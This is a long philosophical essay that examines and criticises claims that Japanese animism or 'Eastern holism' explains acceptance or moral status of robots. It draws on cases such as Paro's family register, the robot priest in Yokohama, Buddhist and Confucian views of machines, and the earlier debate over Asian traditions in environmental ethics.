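Accounts of Paro's registration give different dates. In the passage Schroeder quotes, Robertson writes that the mayor of Nanto granted the register on 7 November 2010. It listed the inventor, Takanori Shibata, as the father and 17 September 2004 as the date of birth. *Research* (McCoy 2016), a report of a talk Robertson gave in Alaska, gives 7 November 2010 as the birth date, apparently confusing it with the registration date. Kureha's summary of Gunkel puts the registration in 2011. The 2010 date is better supported because it comes with a day and an issuing official, but every account that gives it depends on Robertson.

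Robertson and Šabanović also seem to describe two different kinds of document. Robertson describes a "special family registry" for only one Paro, while Šabanović reports that every Paro comes with a birth certificate styled after a family register, with Nanto as the birthplace. Japanese customers had bought about 2,000 of the robots when Šabanović wrote, so many nursing homes presumably have one of these certificates.

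Robertson told the audience in Alaska that the mayor's document confirmed that "robots have an avenue to citizenship". In a 2018 essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, she called a family register "irrefutable proof" of citizenship, while admitting that Paro's was "gimmicky". Schroeder accepts this and calls Paro the first robot to become a citizen.

This is very probably wrong. As Jones explains, the koseki can record only the family relationships that the Civil Code provides for, and the code has no provision for a man to become the father of a machine. Registry officials reject filings that do not fit. A mayor's office runs the register under national law, so a mayor cannot create a new kind of citizen. The argument from Paro's "father" also gets the order backwards. A child of a Japanese parent is Japanese by law, and the register then records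 it, but entering a name on a form does not create a parent-child relationship.

None of these accounts mentions anything that Paro could do afterwards, such as inherit from Shibata or apply for a passport, or anything that Shibata owed it. The document was most likely ceremonial. Jones proposes a register for robots modelled on the koseki, but lawmakers would still have to create it. It would identify a robot's maker, programmer, owner and user, so that everyone knew who was responsible for the robot. He does not recommend the koseki for regulating people, and he thinks its rigid line between insiders and outsiders is more useful for machines. Even a legally valid entry for a robot could therefore be a means of control, like a car's number plate, without giving the robot any rights.

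### A seal, a chatbot and a Saudi citizen

The registration of a live seal had caused a similar argument seven years before Paro's. In February 2003, a ward of Yokohama registered Tama-chan, a stray seal that had become popular in the local rivers, after kindergarten children applied on its behalf. According to The Japan Times' *Ward registers wayward seal as resident* (2003), the seal's card gave the name Tamao Nishi, an address on the riverbank and a family register in the Bering Sea.

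Ten days later, about twenty foreign residents and supporters demonstrated in the ward, some in seal costumes and some with whiskers painted on their faces. The Japan Times' *Foreigners seek same rights as seal* (2003) reports that they wanted residence cards for long-term foreign residents, which would help them when applying for driving licences and housing loans. A column from the time, *Residency Certificates and Foreigners*, conceded that everyone knew the seal's certificate was a joke, but added that the joke was hard to enjoy for people legally barred from having a certificate themselves.

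The protest shows that Robertson's point about exclusion does not depend on robots. But Tama-chan is a problem for her explanation, because its papers listed its family as being abroad. She could reply that the ward gave it a Japanese name. A simpler explanation seems to be that people liked the seal and that it would never ask for the things residents ask for, such as a housing loan. The same explanation covers the cartoon characters that Robertson, quoted by Wenger, lists with robots and animals as recipients of citizenship and residency. Officials who give a cartoon character a residence card presumably don't think it can be wronged.

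In November 2017 Tokyo's Shibuya ward made a chatbot called Shibuya Mirai an honorary resident. Microsoft helped build the chatbot, which had no body and talked with people on the messaging app Line as a seven-year-old boy. The ward hoped it would make local government more approachable. Kitano's account of spirits in tools hardly applies to a new chatbot.

Two years earlier, the same ward had begun issuing partnership certificates to same-sex couples, who cannot be registered as married in the koseki. Jones says that similar certificates in Sapporo create no legal rights but help couples claim life insurance and family discounts on mobile phones. A symbolic certificate can therefore have practical value for a holder who is able to use it.

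A month before Mirai's registration, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by a Hong Kong company. Animism can hardly explain the decision, because the country's official form of Islam condemns the veneration of spirits in objects. Descent from a Saudi father can't explain it either. Critics immediately made a complaint much like Robertson's, pointing out that millions of migrant workers in the country had almost no prospect of citizenship and that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad.

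These cases suggest that a government can honour a robot without animism and without regarding it as one of its own people. Each served as publicity. Nanto was promoting a local product, Shibuya was promoting a digital service, and Saudi Arabia was trying to impress technology investors.

### Robots or foreign carers

Robertson also argues that Japanese governments promoted robots partly so that an ageing country could manage without immigrants. Schroeder quotes her report that nationwide surveys suggest Japanese people are more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. Koudela (2019), in *Robots Instead of Immigrants*, likewise connects Japan's shrinking population, restrictive immigration policy and state support for robotics.

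The motive is plausible, because robots don't need visas, bring families or ask for the vote. The surveys are harder to interpret, because a person can prefer a robot to a foreign carer while wanting neither. Her answer would then reflect her view of foreigners more than her view of robots.

Japan does not seem to have chosen robots over immigrants, since its care homes are closer to having many foreign staff and few robots than the reverse. Care workers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam had been coming under trade agreements since 2008, but in small numbers, and they had to pass a national examination in Japanese to stay on. In December 2018 the government of Shinzo Abe, who had commissioned Innovation 25, passed a law creating the Specified Skilled Worker visa. It opened in April 2019 and covers nursing care among other industries.

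The government planned for up to 60,000 care workers in the first five years. The pandemic kept the number well below that, but by the end of 2024 more than 40,000 people held the status for care work. The government raised the ceiling to 135,000 for the five years from April 2024. Care robots, by contrast, were still rare in 2019.

This counts against the idea that robots would replace migrants in care, which Robertson described as an official hope and popular articles often repeat as fact. It counts much less against her point about membership, because Japan has admitted foreign carers largely as temporary labour. Most care workers on the new visa can stay for five years at most and cannot bring their families, unless they pass the national examination and move to another status. None of them gets a family register without naturalising.

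### What the contrast can prove

Reviewers have accused Robertson of some of the faults she criticises. Riyoko Shibe and Paul Tebble, reviewing her book for the Japan Society, say that she contests essentialism but sometimes makes broad generalisations about "the Japanese" herself. Felix Borthwick, in another review, objects that she simplifies Japanese politics by presenting authority as flowing from the top down.

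Borthwick's objection matters because a city, a ward and the national parliament are different bodies. The mayor of Nanto could honour a robot but could not give a Korean neighbour Japanese nationality, so the contrast doesn't show that any one official was inconsistent. We may still learn something about public opinion from it. Robertson reports that the press covered Paro's register favourably, which suggests that few journalists asked which people could not have one.

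Her explanation, that the welcome depends on Japaneseness, could be tested. A French company did much of the work on Pepper, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner is American, yet both have had devoted owners in Japan. If nationality determined the welcome, people should have been noticeably cooler towards them. Researchers could show two groups of Japanese respondents the same robot, describe it as Japanese to one group and foreign to the other, and ask both whether they would want it in the house.

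The contrast refutes the flattering idea that a society that is kind to robots must also be generous about whom it includes. Even if the test came out in her favour, it would not refute animism, because people can see spirits in rocks and tools, and treat their own objects reverently, while disliking strangers or being rude to their neighbours.

The register is weak evidence about moral status for both sides. A French tourist in Osaka has no koseki, but everyone agrees that a thief who takes her purse wrongs her. A company has legal rights but can't suffer. Since legal membership and moral status often don't coincide, the register doesn't show that the Korean residents it excludes can't be wronged, or that Paro, which it includes, can be. This also weakens Gunkel's counterexample. If he wants to show that some people in Japan regard robots as more than tools, the owners who mourned their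 AIBOs are a better example than a mayor's certificate.

Even a real inconsistency would not show that robots lack moral status. In 1822 the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, when women and most men could not vote. That was a good reason to extend the vote, but not to conclude that cattle felt nothing. Similarly, Robertson's comparison gives Japan a reason to treat its foreign residents better, but it is not evidence about whether robots have moral status. The comparison is relevant to which problem is more urgent, because a Korean resident can describe how exclusion harms her, while nobody has shown that the certificate made any difference to Paro.

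## Eastern holism as a claim about many cultures

Shinto is a Japanese religion, so it can't explain why people in China or South Korea would accept robots easily. Writers who extend the claim to those countries usually appeal to "Eastern" thought in general. They call it holistic, meaning that in it the world is one connected whole, so there is no sharp line between humans and machines.

The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) contrasts "Asian cultures", which see AI as a force for good, with a Western world that fears a dystopian future. Its examples of Western fear include *The Matrix*, which borrowed heavily from the Japanese animation *Ghost in the Shell*. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees calls China, Japan and South Korea "far more welcoming" to machine intelligence, and cites a 2018 survey in which 65 per cent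 of Chinese people expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities. Rees asks whether culture, politics, industry or religion explains the difference. The question is fair because people can expect better jobs without holding any view about the unity of the world.

### The best versions of the claim

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case in psychology in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. They offer historical, religious and exposure explanations for why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners. They suggest that early societies in both regions were animist and that their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. Buddhism and Shinto continued to place people among other beings with spirits. Medieval Christianity ranked everything from rocks up to God, with human beings near the top, and secular Westerners later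 kept humanity at the centre.

Yam and colleagues also explain how such a ranking could make people dislike machines. People favour members of their own group, and a strict line between humans and everything else puts machines outside it. For people who think humanity is superior, a clever machine also threatens their sense of being special as well as their jobs. Under the exposure explanation, Asians also meet more robots, in daily life and in friendly stories such as *Doraemon*, about a robot cat who lives with a family.

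Many people no longer hold the old beliefs, so Yam and colleagues need to explain how a tradition's influence could outlast those beliefs. They cite research in which people from rice-farming regions of China still think more holistically than people from wheat-farming regions. This suggests that history can have a lasting effect on how people think. But it also shows that people in different parts of China think differently, which complicates a theory about the East as a whole.

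They acknowledge that the comparative findings are mixed and that most of their proposed mechanisms remain "untested", and they regard cultural differences as relative. They also share Bartneck's suspicion that familiarity can backfire.

Like most statements about Japan and robots, their article concerns acceptance rather than moral status. Their evidence includes Korean doctors who liked AI because it could analyse large amounts of clinical data, and Chinese workers who thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a person did. They also cite sex robots, which customers buy or rent by the hour, as a sign that Asians are receptive to machines. All of these people could regard the machine as useful property.

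In *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, Jecker and Nakazawa (2022) start from a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents from around the world. Most of the documents endorsed transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Fewer mentioned beneficence, freedom, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. Jecker and Nakazawa argue that the common values are precautionary and reflect Western fears of robots, while the rarer ones are hopeful and fit Japanese attitudes. They recommend guidelines that combine all eleven, and draw on Japan's Moonshot programme to develop the hopeful ones.

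They may well be right that guidelines include too little about what AI is good for. How they assign values to cultures is less convincing. Freedom and dignity are central to Kant and to European human rights law, so it seems odd to classify them as Japanese. Jobin's team counted how often each value appeared, which doesn't show where the value came from. Guidelines may also focus on harm simply because people usually write them to prevent it.

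Even the hopeful values mostly concern benefits to people. Jecker and Nakazawa define beneficence as human flourishing and dignity as support for basic human capabilities. Solidarity comes closest to including robots, since it means making them part of valued relationships, but a hospital could follow all eleven values and still treat its robots as equipment.

They also write that the Japanese approach tends to regard humans and robots as "a harmonious whole". A woman and her pacemaker form a harmonious whole too, and nobody thinks that a surgeon who replaces the pacemaker wrongs it. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia’s Robot Revolution* states the missing step, claiming that shared characteristics between humans and robots "would imply that they have similar moral status". Whether they do depends on the characteristics, since people and refrigerators both have a weight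 and a temperature, but these properties don't affect whether someone can wrong them.

### Three meanings of holism

Writers on robots use "holism" to mean a way of thinking, a theory of what the world is like, or an ethical ideal. A person can accept any one of these without the others.

The psychology paper *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) defines holistic thought as attending to the whole context and explaining events by the relationships within it. Holistic thinkers also expect change and look for a middle way between opposing claims. Analytic thinkers detach an object from its context, assign it to a category and apply rules about that category. The paper traces the difference to ancient China and Greece. Aristotle, for example, explained a falling stone by a property of the stone, its "gravity", whereas Chinese thinkers recognised that events depend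 on a field of forces and correctly explained the tides.

Nisbett and colleagues think that people who depend closely on one another learn to watch their surroundings, and that this affects what they believe about causes and, in turn, how they reason. The researchers' own experiments, mostly comparing East Asians with Americans, supported the theory.

A newer test, *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025), gave 993 university students simple visual tasks, such as finding a shape hidden in a larger pattern. The countries differed, but not in the way Nisbett's theory predicted. The team reports in the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) that Filipino students performed much like Slovak ones. These results don't refute Nisbett, because the tasks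 measured perception rather than reasoning, and Taiwan was the only East Asian society in the sample. But they make it risky to assume that "Easterners" in general see the world holistically.

Suppose they do, though. Someone who attends to context may notice more about a robot's relationships, including those with the company that profits from it and the worker it replaced. Yam and colleagues suggest that holistic thinkers might see a machine as good for consumers but bad for some employees. This is a fuller view of how the machine affects people, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can wrong the machine.

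Holism, as a theory of the world, is the claim that everything depends on everything else, and Buddhist writers often start from it. The Immanent Frame's *For all intents and purposes (the ecology)* (2025) applies ideas from Yogācāra, a Buddhist school that analyses how mind and world shape each other, to large language models. It recommends attending to the material and cultural conditions behind the technology so that people can make it serve human interests. Elaine Lai, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, also starts from interdependence, but thinks that if intelligence meant caring for others, it would not be so absurd to imagine the Dalai Lama's next reincarnation as a machine.

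Interdependence gives no reason to prefer either of these two responses, because it is equally true of everything. A landfill depends on its surroundings as much as a robot does. If that were enough for moral status, everything would have it, and robots would not be a special case.

A related mistake is to infer feeling from buddha-nature, which Masahiro Mori attributed to his robots. Simonds (2023) notes in *Expanding Sentience* that some East Asian Buddhists attribute buddha-nature to mountains and rivers, but that every Buddhist tradition, in its account of ordinary reality, treats sentience as a quality of individual beings. Mori could therefore be right that his robots had buddha-nature even if they felt nothing.

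As an ethical ideal, holism means harmony. Nisbett and colleagues describe Confucianism, the chief moral system of China, as an elaboration of the duties between ruler and subject, parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friend and friend. Harmony exists when each person performs a role without overstepping it. Robots could have a place in such an order, but it might be a very low one. A servant who never complains can help keep a household harmonious even while being treated badly.

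A defender could add a premise to any of these, for instance that taking part in a relationship is enough to give a being moral status. But that premise is the relational view, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel defend on other grounds, and it faces the same objections whether or not anyone calls it Eastern.

### What Buddhists and Confucians say about machines

Buddhists disagree about whether a machine could be sentient. *Could the Dali Lama Reincarnate in a Computer?* (2016) reprints a conversation, first published in 1992, between the Dalai Lama and the biologist Francisco Varela. The Dalai Lama said it was very difficult to deny that a computer could be a living being. He thought its consciousness would have to come from an existing stream of consciousness that took the computer as its physical basis, much as it takes a body at birth, and not from the circuits.

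An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle concludes that people owe ChatGPT no more than they owe a lawn mower, because neither can suffer. It allows that everything, including stones, may be conscious in some sense, but holds that this kind of consciousness doesn't make it wrong to break a stone.

Simonds takes a position between these two. The Tibetan term for a sentient being means "mind-possessor", and he argues that plants and slime moulds probably qualify because their choices suggest desire and aversion. He excludes current AI, citing LaMDA, a Google chatbot that he says could not perceive the world and gave no evidence of a mind except its words. This argument is already dated, since many AI systems now process images and sound, and some control robots. People can also observe the choices an AI agent makes. If a slime mould's inconsistent choices between foods are evidence of a mind,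 Simonds needs to explain why a machine's choices are not.

The bioethicist James Hughes argues, according to Buddhistdoor Global, that an AI would need craving and ignorance to be sentient in the Buddhist sense. He concludes that building one might be wrong, because its makers could condemn it to suffering it had no way to overcome.

These four authors ask whether a particular machine has a mind or can suffer, much as a Western philosopher who bases moral status on sentience would. They disagree mainly about which machines, if any, meet that condition. None of them argues that machines have moral status on the ground that all things are one.

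Among Confucians, the debate is more about what kind of respect a robot could deserve. In 2023 Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, two US-based business ethicists, argued that robots should have rites instead of rights. By a rite they mean any shared practice through which people show that they value one another, even a handshake. In announcing the work, Carnegie Mellon University explained that Kim considers rights often adversarial, whereas role obligations fit the Confucian aim of harmony.

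Kim and Strudler illustrate this with basketball. If a guard fails to pass to a teammate who is free under the basket, the guard has let down the team. Any player may say so, but the teammate has no special claim to the ball. Likewise, an engineer who recklessly endangers a robot during a rescue exercise fails in her role on a team that includes the robot, but doesn't violate the robot's rights. Kicking the robot to test its balance may be acceptable, but kicking it for fun is not, because it corrupts the person who does it.

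This is an alternative to the usual debate about robot rights, and it shows that someone can want people to treat robots with ceremony while denying robots any rights. Whether it makes robots moral patients is less clear. Kim and Strudler accept that robots can have moral status, but if the only wrong is to the team or to the kicker's character, the kicker has not wronged the robot. They also concede that the Confucian model works for families and teams, and that people elsewhere should fall back on individual rights. A robot travelling among strangers, as hitchBOT did, would have no role or rights to protect it.

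Confucian ideas can also count against robots. Yam and colleagues suggest that Asians may reject robot carers because Confucians expect children to look after their ageing parents themselves. Even the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, can be cited on both sides. Kim and Strudler quote a passage in which Confucius compliments a student by calling him a jade vessel for sacrifices. In another, he says that a noble person is not a vessel, using the same Chinese word, which can also mean "tool". Di Toro (2026) takes the title of *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* from that second passage. She reports that the debate on AI ethics is as intense in China as in Western countries.

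### Japan, China and South Korea

Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, asked whether Japan, China and South Korea each treat AI and robots more as tools or as partners. She found differences between the countries, and between government policy and popular culture within each one. Buddhism and Confucianism have influenced all three countries, so their views should be fairly similar if a shared heritage of holism determined how people see machines. Heath (2020) summarises Gal's evidence for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

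South Korea comes closest to treating AI as a tool. Its policies place human beings clearly above machines, a hierarchy that writers usually attribute to Christianity. Its 2018 guidelines warn against developing AI with "antisocial" characteristics. Korean television dramas, however, often portray robots as friends, relatives or lovers.

The Chinese government and large Chinese companies also tend to treat AI as a tool. But a group led by the researcher Yi Zeng has proposed principles of harmony under which AI should have privacy and people should not be biased against it. A robot monk called Xian'er has more than a million followers on social media.

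Gal places Japan nearest the partner end because of its popular culture, academic thought and local practices. But Japan's official principles are moving away from that end. According to Heath, a government council warned against depending too much on AI and stressed human dignity, much as the Koreans had.

Gal's placements are judgements based on documents and examples, so another researcher might arrange the countries differently. Policies also change, and Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *AI Governance in East Asia*, now compares separate AI acts in South Korea and Japan. But "the East draws no line between humans and machines" would be a poor summary of any of the three countries. People within each country also disagree. A Goethe-Institut report on AI in South Korea cites a study that found the country deeply divided by generation, gender and region.

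These three countries are also a small part of Asia. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that they draw mainly on China, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and that there is little research on South and Southeast Asia, where about a third of the world's people live. Most Filipinos are Catholic and most Indonesians are Muslim. If belief in one God who made humans special causes the Western fear of robots, it should cause the same fear in the Philippines and Indonesia.

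### The West draws the line in different places

Western thought includes famous attempts to separate people from machines. *AI and Animals* (Bowen 2023) notes that René Descartes was intrigued by automata. He thought that animals' bodies were machines but that human beings also had an immaterial mind. About a century later, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected this exception in *Man a Machine* (1747), arguing that people are machines too. A blunter denial that people differ from machines is hard to find in any Asian tradition. In the 1730s, Jacques de Vaucanson had already delighted Paris with a mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest its food.

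Ordinary behaviour doesn't fit the stereotype either. Western drivers plead with their cars. Jecker and Nakazawa describe American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who worked with PackBots, small bomb-disposal robots. The soldiers reportedly gave the robots medals and promotions and held funerals for those beyond repair, and one ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue his. Somebody would probably have cited Shinto to explain the same behaviour in Japanese soldiers.

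Jecker and Nakazawa also mention friendly robots in American films, including R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and WALL-E, but think threatening ones predominate. They may be right, but counting villains doesn't measure affection for robots very well. Frightening robots make for easy plots, and audiences who enjoyed *The Terminator* still bought and named robot vacuum cleaners.

Christian belief can also lead people to believe that a machine has a soul. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that LaMDA was a person and that he based this opinion on his religious beliefs. Simonds quotes him as writing, "Who am I to tell God where he can and can't put souls?" Most Christians would not agree with him, but his reasoning relies on God's power, which is as orthodox a Christian idea as human uniqueness.

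Philosophers in Europe and America have defended robots for decades. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the civil rights of robots in 1964 and compared discrimination based on what a body is made of to discrimination based on skin colour. He also helped found functionalism, which supports the idea that machines could be moral patients more directly than any kind of holism does. On this view, a robot that worked in the relevant ways like a being that suffers would also suffer, and anyone who thinks suffering matters would have to take that into account. Kim and Strudler themselves rely on functionalism in their most confident explanation of how a future robot could take part in Confucian rites.

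### When a broad contrast is useful

Defenders of these comparisons can fairly reply that a broad contrast is a useful first approximation and that, as Phillips says, social analysis is impossible without generalisation. Yam and colleagues point out that most social science research on new technology has used Western participants, although companies deploy much of the technology in Asia. A psychologist who assumed that everyone reacts to robots as her own students do would be generalising more crudely than these comparisons do, and would be less likely to notice it.

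Jecker and Nakazawa worry that AI guidelines present Western values as universal. If a committee in Brussels had considered only how AI might cause harm, it could learn what it had missed by asking what planners in Tokyo hoped to gain from AI. The question would be worth asking even if half of Japan disagreed with the planners.

A contrast between cultures is most useful when it is precise enough to be tested and proved wrong. Nisbett's theory predicted how people in different places would perform on certain tasks, so Lacko's team could test it, and they found that the results didn't match its predictions. The World Economic Forum's contrast between Asian hope and Western fear is much harder to test, because its supporters can treat friendly American robots or frightening Japanese ones as exceptions.

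Jecker and Nakazawa do better on some of the questions drawn from Narayan and Phillips for judging claims about cultures. They say they use "Japanese" and "Western" only to mean that a trait is widespread, and they acknowledge that Tezuka drew on European stories when he created Astro Boy. They are less careful later, when they write of the "unbridled enthusiasm" of Japanese narratives.

Another test of a claim is whether it still works without the word "Eastern". Kim and Strudler's argument does, because a British reader who has never read the *Analects* can still ask whether role obligations would work better than rights. The claim that "Easterners accept robots because they think holistically" explains something if researchers have measured holistic thinking separately and found that people who score higher are also friendlier to robots. If the main evidence of holistic thinking is that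 people accept robots, the claim is circular.

The same danger arises when a writer can choose among several Eastern traditions. Yam and colleagues use animism to explain why temples in Japan accept robot priests, and Confucian duty to predict that families will reject robot carers. Both ideas may be correct, but a writer who chose between them only after seeing the results could explain any outcome by "Eastern culture". A researcher could avoid this by asking Singaporeans how strongly they feel about caring for their parents themselves, and then whether they would accept a robot carer. If those with the strongest sense of duty were no more reluctant than others, that would be evidence against the Confucian explanation.

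## Citing a tradition for a conclusion reached on other grounds

Philosophers can also engage in selective citation, which means citing a text or custom because it supports a conclusion they already hold and leaving out whatever counts against that conclusion. Someone who already thinks that robots deserve moral consideration will almost certainly find a passage to support this view in two thousand years of Asian writing. Selective citation needn't be dishonest, because people tend to stop looking once they have found what they wanted.

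The easiest way to cite a tradition for a conclusion reached on other grounds is to quote only the passages that support it. Mahayana Buddhists speak of bodhisattvas, who work for the enlightenment of others and vow to enlighten even the last blade of grass. This idea is useful to anyone who wants to extend moral concern to machines. But the Indian philosopher Candrakīrti, also a Mahayana Buddhist, has the Buddha call the world "a lie, a childish babble, an illusion". *Can the East Help the West to Value Nature?* (Rolston, 1987) mentions both. A reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of Buddhism depending on which it was.

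A writer can also cut a passage off too early, for instance by quoting the line about inanimate and animate objects from Ōi's AIBO prayer without the later word "seemingly", which White and Katsuno chose with care. Another fault is to treat one school as the whole tradition. Indra's net, a vast net of gems in which each gem reflects all the others, comes from one group of scriptures, and the schools that built on them, such as Huayan in China, are a small part of Buddhism. Yet writers often present the image as the Buddhist view of the world.

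Outsiders can misread a tradition even when they quote it completely and accurately. The anthropologist Keesing, in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts*, warned that the search for the exotic leads his colleagues to read selectively and to mistake conventional metaphors for theories about the world. A Japanese mother who tells her daughter that there are seven gods in each grain of rice may only want her to stop spilling it. English speakers likewise say that the sun rises without meaning that it moves around the earth.

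### The robot priest in Yokohama

The most common fault in writing about robots is repeating a secondary source without checking it. One example is the story of a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, which Gygi traced from *Colors* magazine through Geraci to Jensen and Blok. None of them relied on the report Hills wrote for the *Sydney Morning Herald* in May 1993 after visiting the chapel.

Hills reports that Hideo Yoshino, the head of a construction company, had decided the year before to enter the funeral business. He spent A$18 million on a chapel of glass and stainless steel, and the robot cost nearly A$500,000. He hoped to profit from the 1,300 graves behind the chapel, at A$44,000 for a perpetual lease. According to the curator, Tohru Sakurai, the company built the robot to promote the cemetery. The advertised free service was probably only for people who had paid for a grave. The chapel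 had sold 200 graves in about seven months.

These details support Gygi's complaint that Jensen and Blok had to present a Buddhist machine as Shinto to make it fit their argument. The robot was chanting a Buddhist sutra when Hills saw it, but its ability to perform Shinto rites complicates the criticism. It could also perform the rites of seven Buddhist sects and two Christian faiths, and at the push of a button, hydraulic lifts brought out one of seven Buddhas, a Catholic Christ or a Protestant one. If the robot is evidence that Shinto believers see spirit in machines, it is equally good evidence that Catholics do, but nobody seems to have used it that way.

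The robot could have had religious meaning despite the commercial motive. Gygi grants this, and notes that Buddhism has always had economic concerns. A widow may have felt that the robot's prayers helped her husband, whatever Yoshino hoped to earn from them. Hills quotes only people who worked for the chapel, not the families who had bought graves, so readers can't tell from his report whether anyone felt this way.

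Six pages after making his claim about Shinto, Geraci reports that factories had dropped the ceremonies, which is evidence against the claim. Šabanović accurately lists him among the scholars who explain the popularity of robots by Shinto animism, but the citation is too brief to include this later evidence. A reader who went no further would think that all his evidence supported that explanation.

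It is also unclear what the ceremonies meant while they lasted. The American robot maker Joseph Engelberger attended one for two new robots at a rural factory. Two Shinto priests chanted in front of an altar with vegetables, fruit and fish, and the general manager asked the thirty-two employees to welcome their new fellow workers. But the priests also blessed the general manager and Engelberger. Such a blessing seems to be a request for safety and good fortune, which people can want for a machine without thinking it has a soul.

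New robot priests provide more examples of this kind. The resident priest of Hotoku-ji, a temple in Kakogawa, told Web Japan that worshippers had come to regard its mechanical priest as "our temple's mascot" and asked where it was when it was away for repairs. eWeek's *AI Robot Monk Debuts in Japan, Offers Spiritual Guidance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Seiji Kumagai of Kyoto University presented Buddharoid, a humanoid that gives spiritual advice. The researchers suggested it could one day help temples that are short of monks. Neither the worshippers' fondness nor the shortage of monks is evidence of a belief that machines contain spirits.

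### The earlier dispute about nature

Environmental philosophers had much the same argument a generation earlier. Lynn White's 1967 article blaming Christianity for the ecological crisis encouraged many readers to look for a better religion in Asia. White thought Zen Buddhism was close to the opposite of the Christian attitude he criticised, but he doubted it could take root in the West because Asian history had shaped it so deeply. He instead recommended Francis of Assisi, a Christian saint who had tried to treat all creatures as equals.

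White's critics soon questioned whether Asian ideas had protected nature even in Asia. In 1968 the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan pointed out that people in China had cleared forests on a huge scale despite Taoist and Buddhist ideals. Buddhist cremation had itself used up timber.

Other philosophers still hoped to learn from Asian traditions. In 1986 Eliot Deutsch described these traditions as a "conceptual resource" for environmental ethics. He used two Indian ideas that don't look promising for the purpose. One was *māyā*, which in Vedānta, a major school of Hindu philosophy, involves a radical break between nature and reality. The other was karma, which he took to involve kinds of human making. From these he developed an attitude he called "natural reverence", in which people work with nature as an artist works with a medium. Deutsch deserves some credit for starting from a doctrine that seems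 to count against him and that others would have left out.

In *Philosophy East and West*, Larson (1987), *"Conceptual Resources" in South Asia for "Environmental Ethics"*, objected to phrases like Deutsch's because they treat ideas as raw materials that one group can extract from another. The paper's subtitle, "The fly is still alive and well in the bottle", refers to Wittgenstein's remark that philosophy should show the fly the way out of the fly-bottle. The joke seems to be that Westerners who search Asia for useful ideas are still caught in the habit of using things up, which caused the environmental problems. The Corner House's *Green Orientalism* makes a similar complaint about environmentalists, quoting the historian of science Donna Haraway on a "cannibalistic western logic" that turns other cultures into resources.

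In the same volume, Rolston asked whether particular Asian doctrines would help anyone who wanted to protect nature. He began with karma and rebirth, which the Japanese Buddhist Daisaku Ikeda had said make all living beings "blood relations". That seems like a reason for kindness, but the doctrine also implies that monkeys and snakes are what they are because of bad karma. Rolston thought a biologist should respect a bull snake for what it is, not because it might once have been somebody's grandmother. On one reading, the doctrine also implies that nothing of ultimate value is lost when a species dies out, since the value is reborn elsewhere.

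He then applied Indra's net to real decisions. Colorado had to choose between more water for its growing cities and the survival of the humpback chub, a fish that cannot live in the lakes behind dams. California officials were deciding whether to shoot several thousand feral goats to save three endangered plants on San Clemente Island. The idea that goats and plants reflect one another equally gives no reason to prefer either. It also would not help a charity with money for only one project choose between the welfare of chatbots and that of chickens.

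Rolston sometimes asked too much of Eastern traditions. The Christian teaching that creation is good doesn't settle whether to shoot the goats either, and Rolston admitted that a metaphysics can't be a blueprint for action. He said nobody should expect to derive Colorado's water law from the example of Dōgen, a Zen master who would drink only half a dipper of water from a stream and pour the rest back. He also proposed Hawaii as a critical test of Eastern influence, since 41 of its 68 unique bird species were extinct or nearly so. The test seems unfair, because American planters and ranchers had done so much to change the islands.

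Rolston concluded that the East had to reformulate its sources considerably before it could preach much to the West. That still treats "the East" as having a single view, and he had deliberately looked for mainstream beliefs instead of those of any one sect. Two years later, he did better in *Respect for life* (1989) by asking whether a single school, Zen, can help to form an environmental ethic. He could then ask Zen Buddhists about particular problems, such as whether compassion extends to wild animals.

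Also in 1989, the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha published the best-known criticism, *Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation*. It challenged deep ecology, a movement that values nature for its own sake and whose American followers often claimed Hindu, Buddhist and Taoist thinkers as forerunners. Guha objected that they lumped together complex traditions, each with its own internal disagreements, and ignored how actively people in those traditions had farmed and reshaped the land. He thought that picturing the East as spiritual and at one with nature denied its people reason and a history of their own. He also described how tiger reserves in India, supported by international conservationists, had displaced poor villagers from their land.

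After these criticisms, careful writers could still learn from Asian thought, but they had to ask what a particular school taught and whether its followers had acted on it. Guha also asked who would be harmed if someone else put the teaching into practice. The idea of "Eastern" harmony with machines has the same weaknesses as the idea of "Eastern" harmony with nature. Criticisms of the earlier idea had been in print for decades, so philosophers who write about robots could have started from these questions.

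### Authority or argument

Rolston's examples point to a dilemma for anyone who cites a tradition in support of moral status for robots. A writer who treats the tradition's agreement as a reason to believe the conclusion must also give weight to teachings in it that the writer would rather reject. If the writer only takes arguments from the tradition, those arguments have to be good on their own merits, and the tradition's age and prestige don't make them any stronger.

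Munakata Taisha, the shrine where the company Tmsuk took its robot Kiyomori, illustrates the problem with appealing to a tradition's authority. The shrine also oversees Okinoshima, a sacred island where women are traditionally not allowed. Anyone who cites the shrine's rites as a reason to include robots in the moral community needs to explain why its rule about the island is not a reason to give women a lower place in it.

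The Dalai Lama's remark that a computer could be a living being raises a similar difficulty, because he was thinking of a kind of rebirth. If he is an authority on machine minds, then copying a conscious program would not produce a second mind unless another stream of consciousness entered the copy. Few philosophers who would like his support believe this. But without rebirth, they lose his reason for thinking that a computer could be conscious, and citing him shows only that a famous person agreed with their conclusion.

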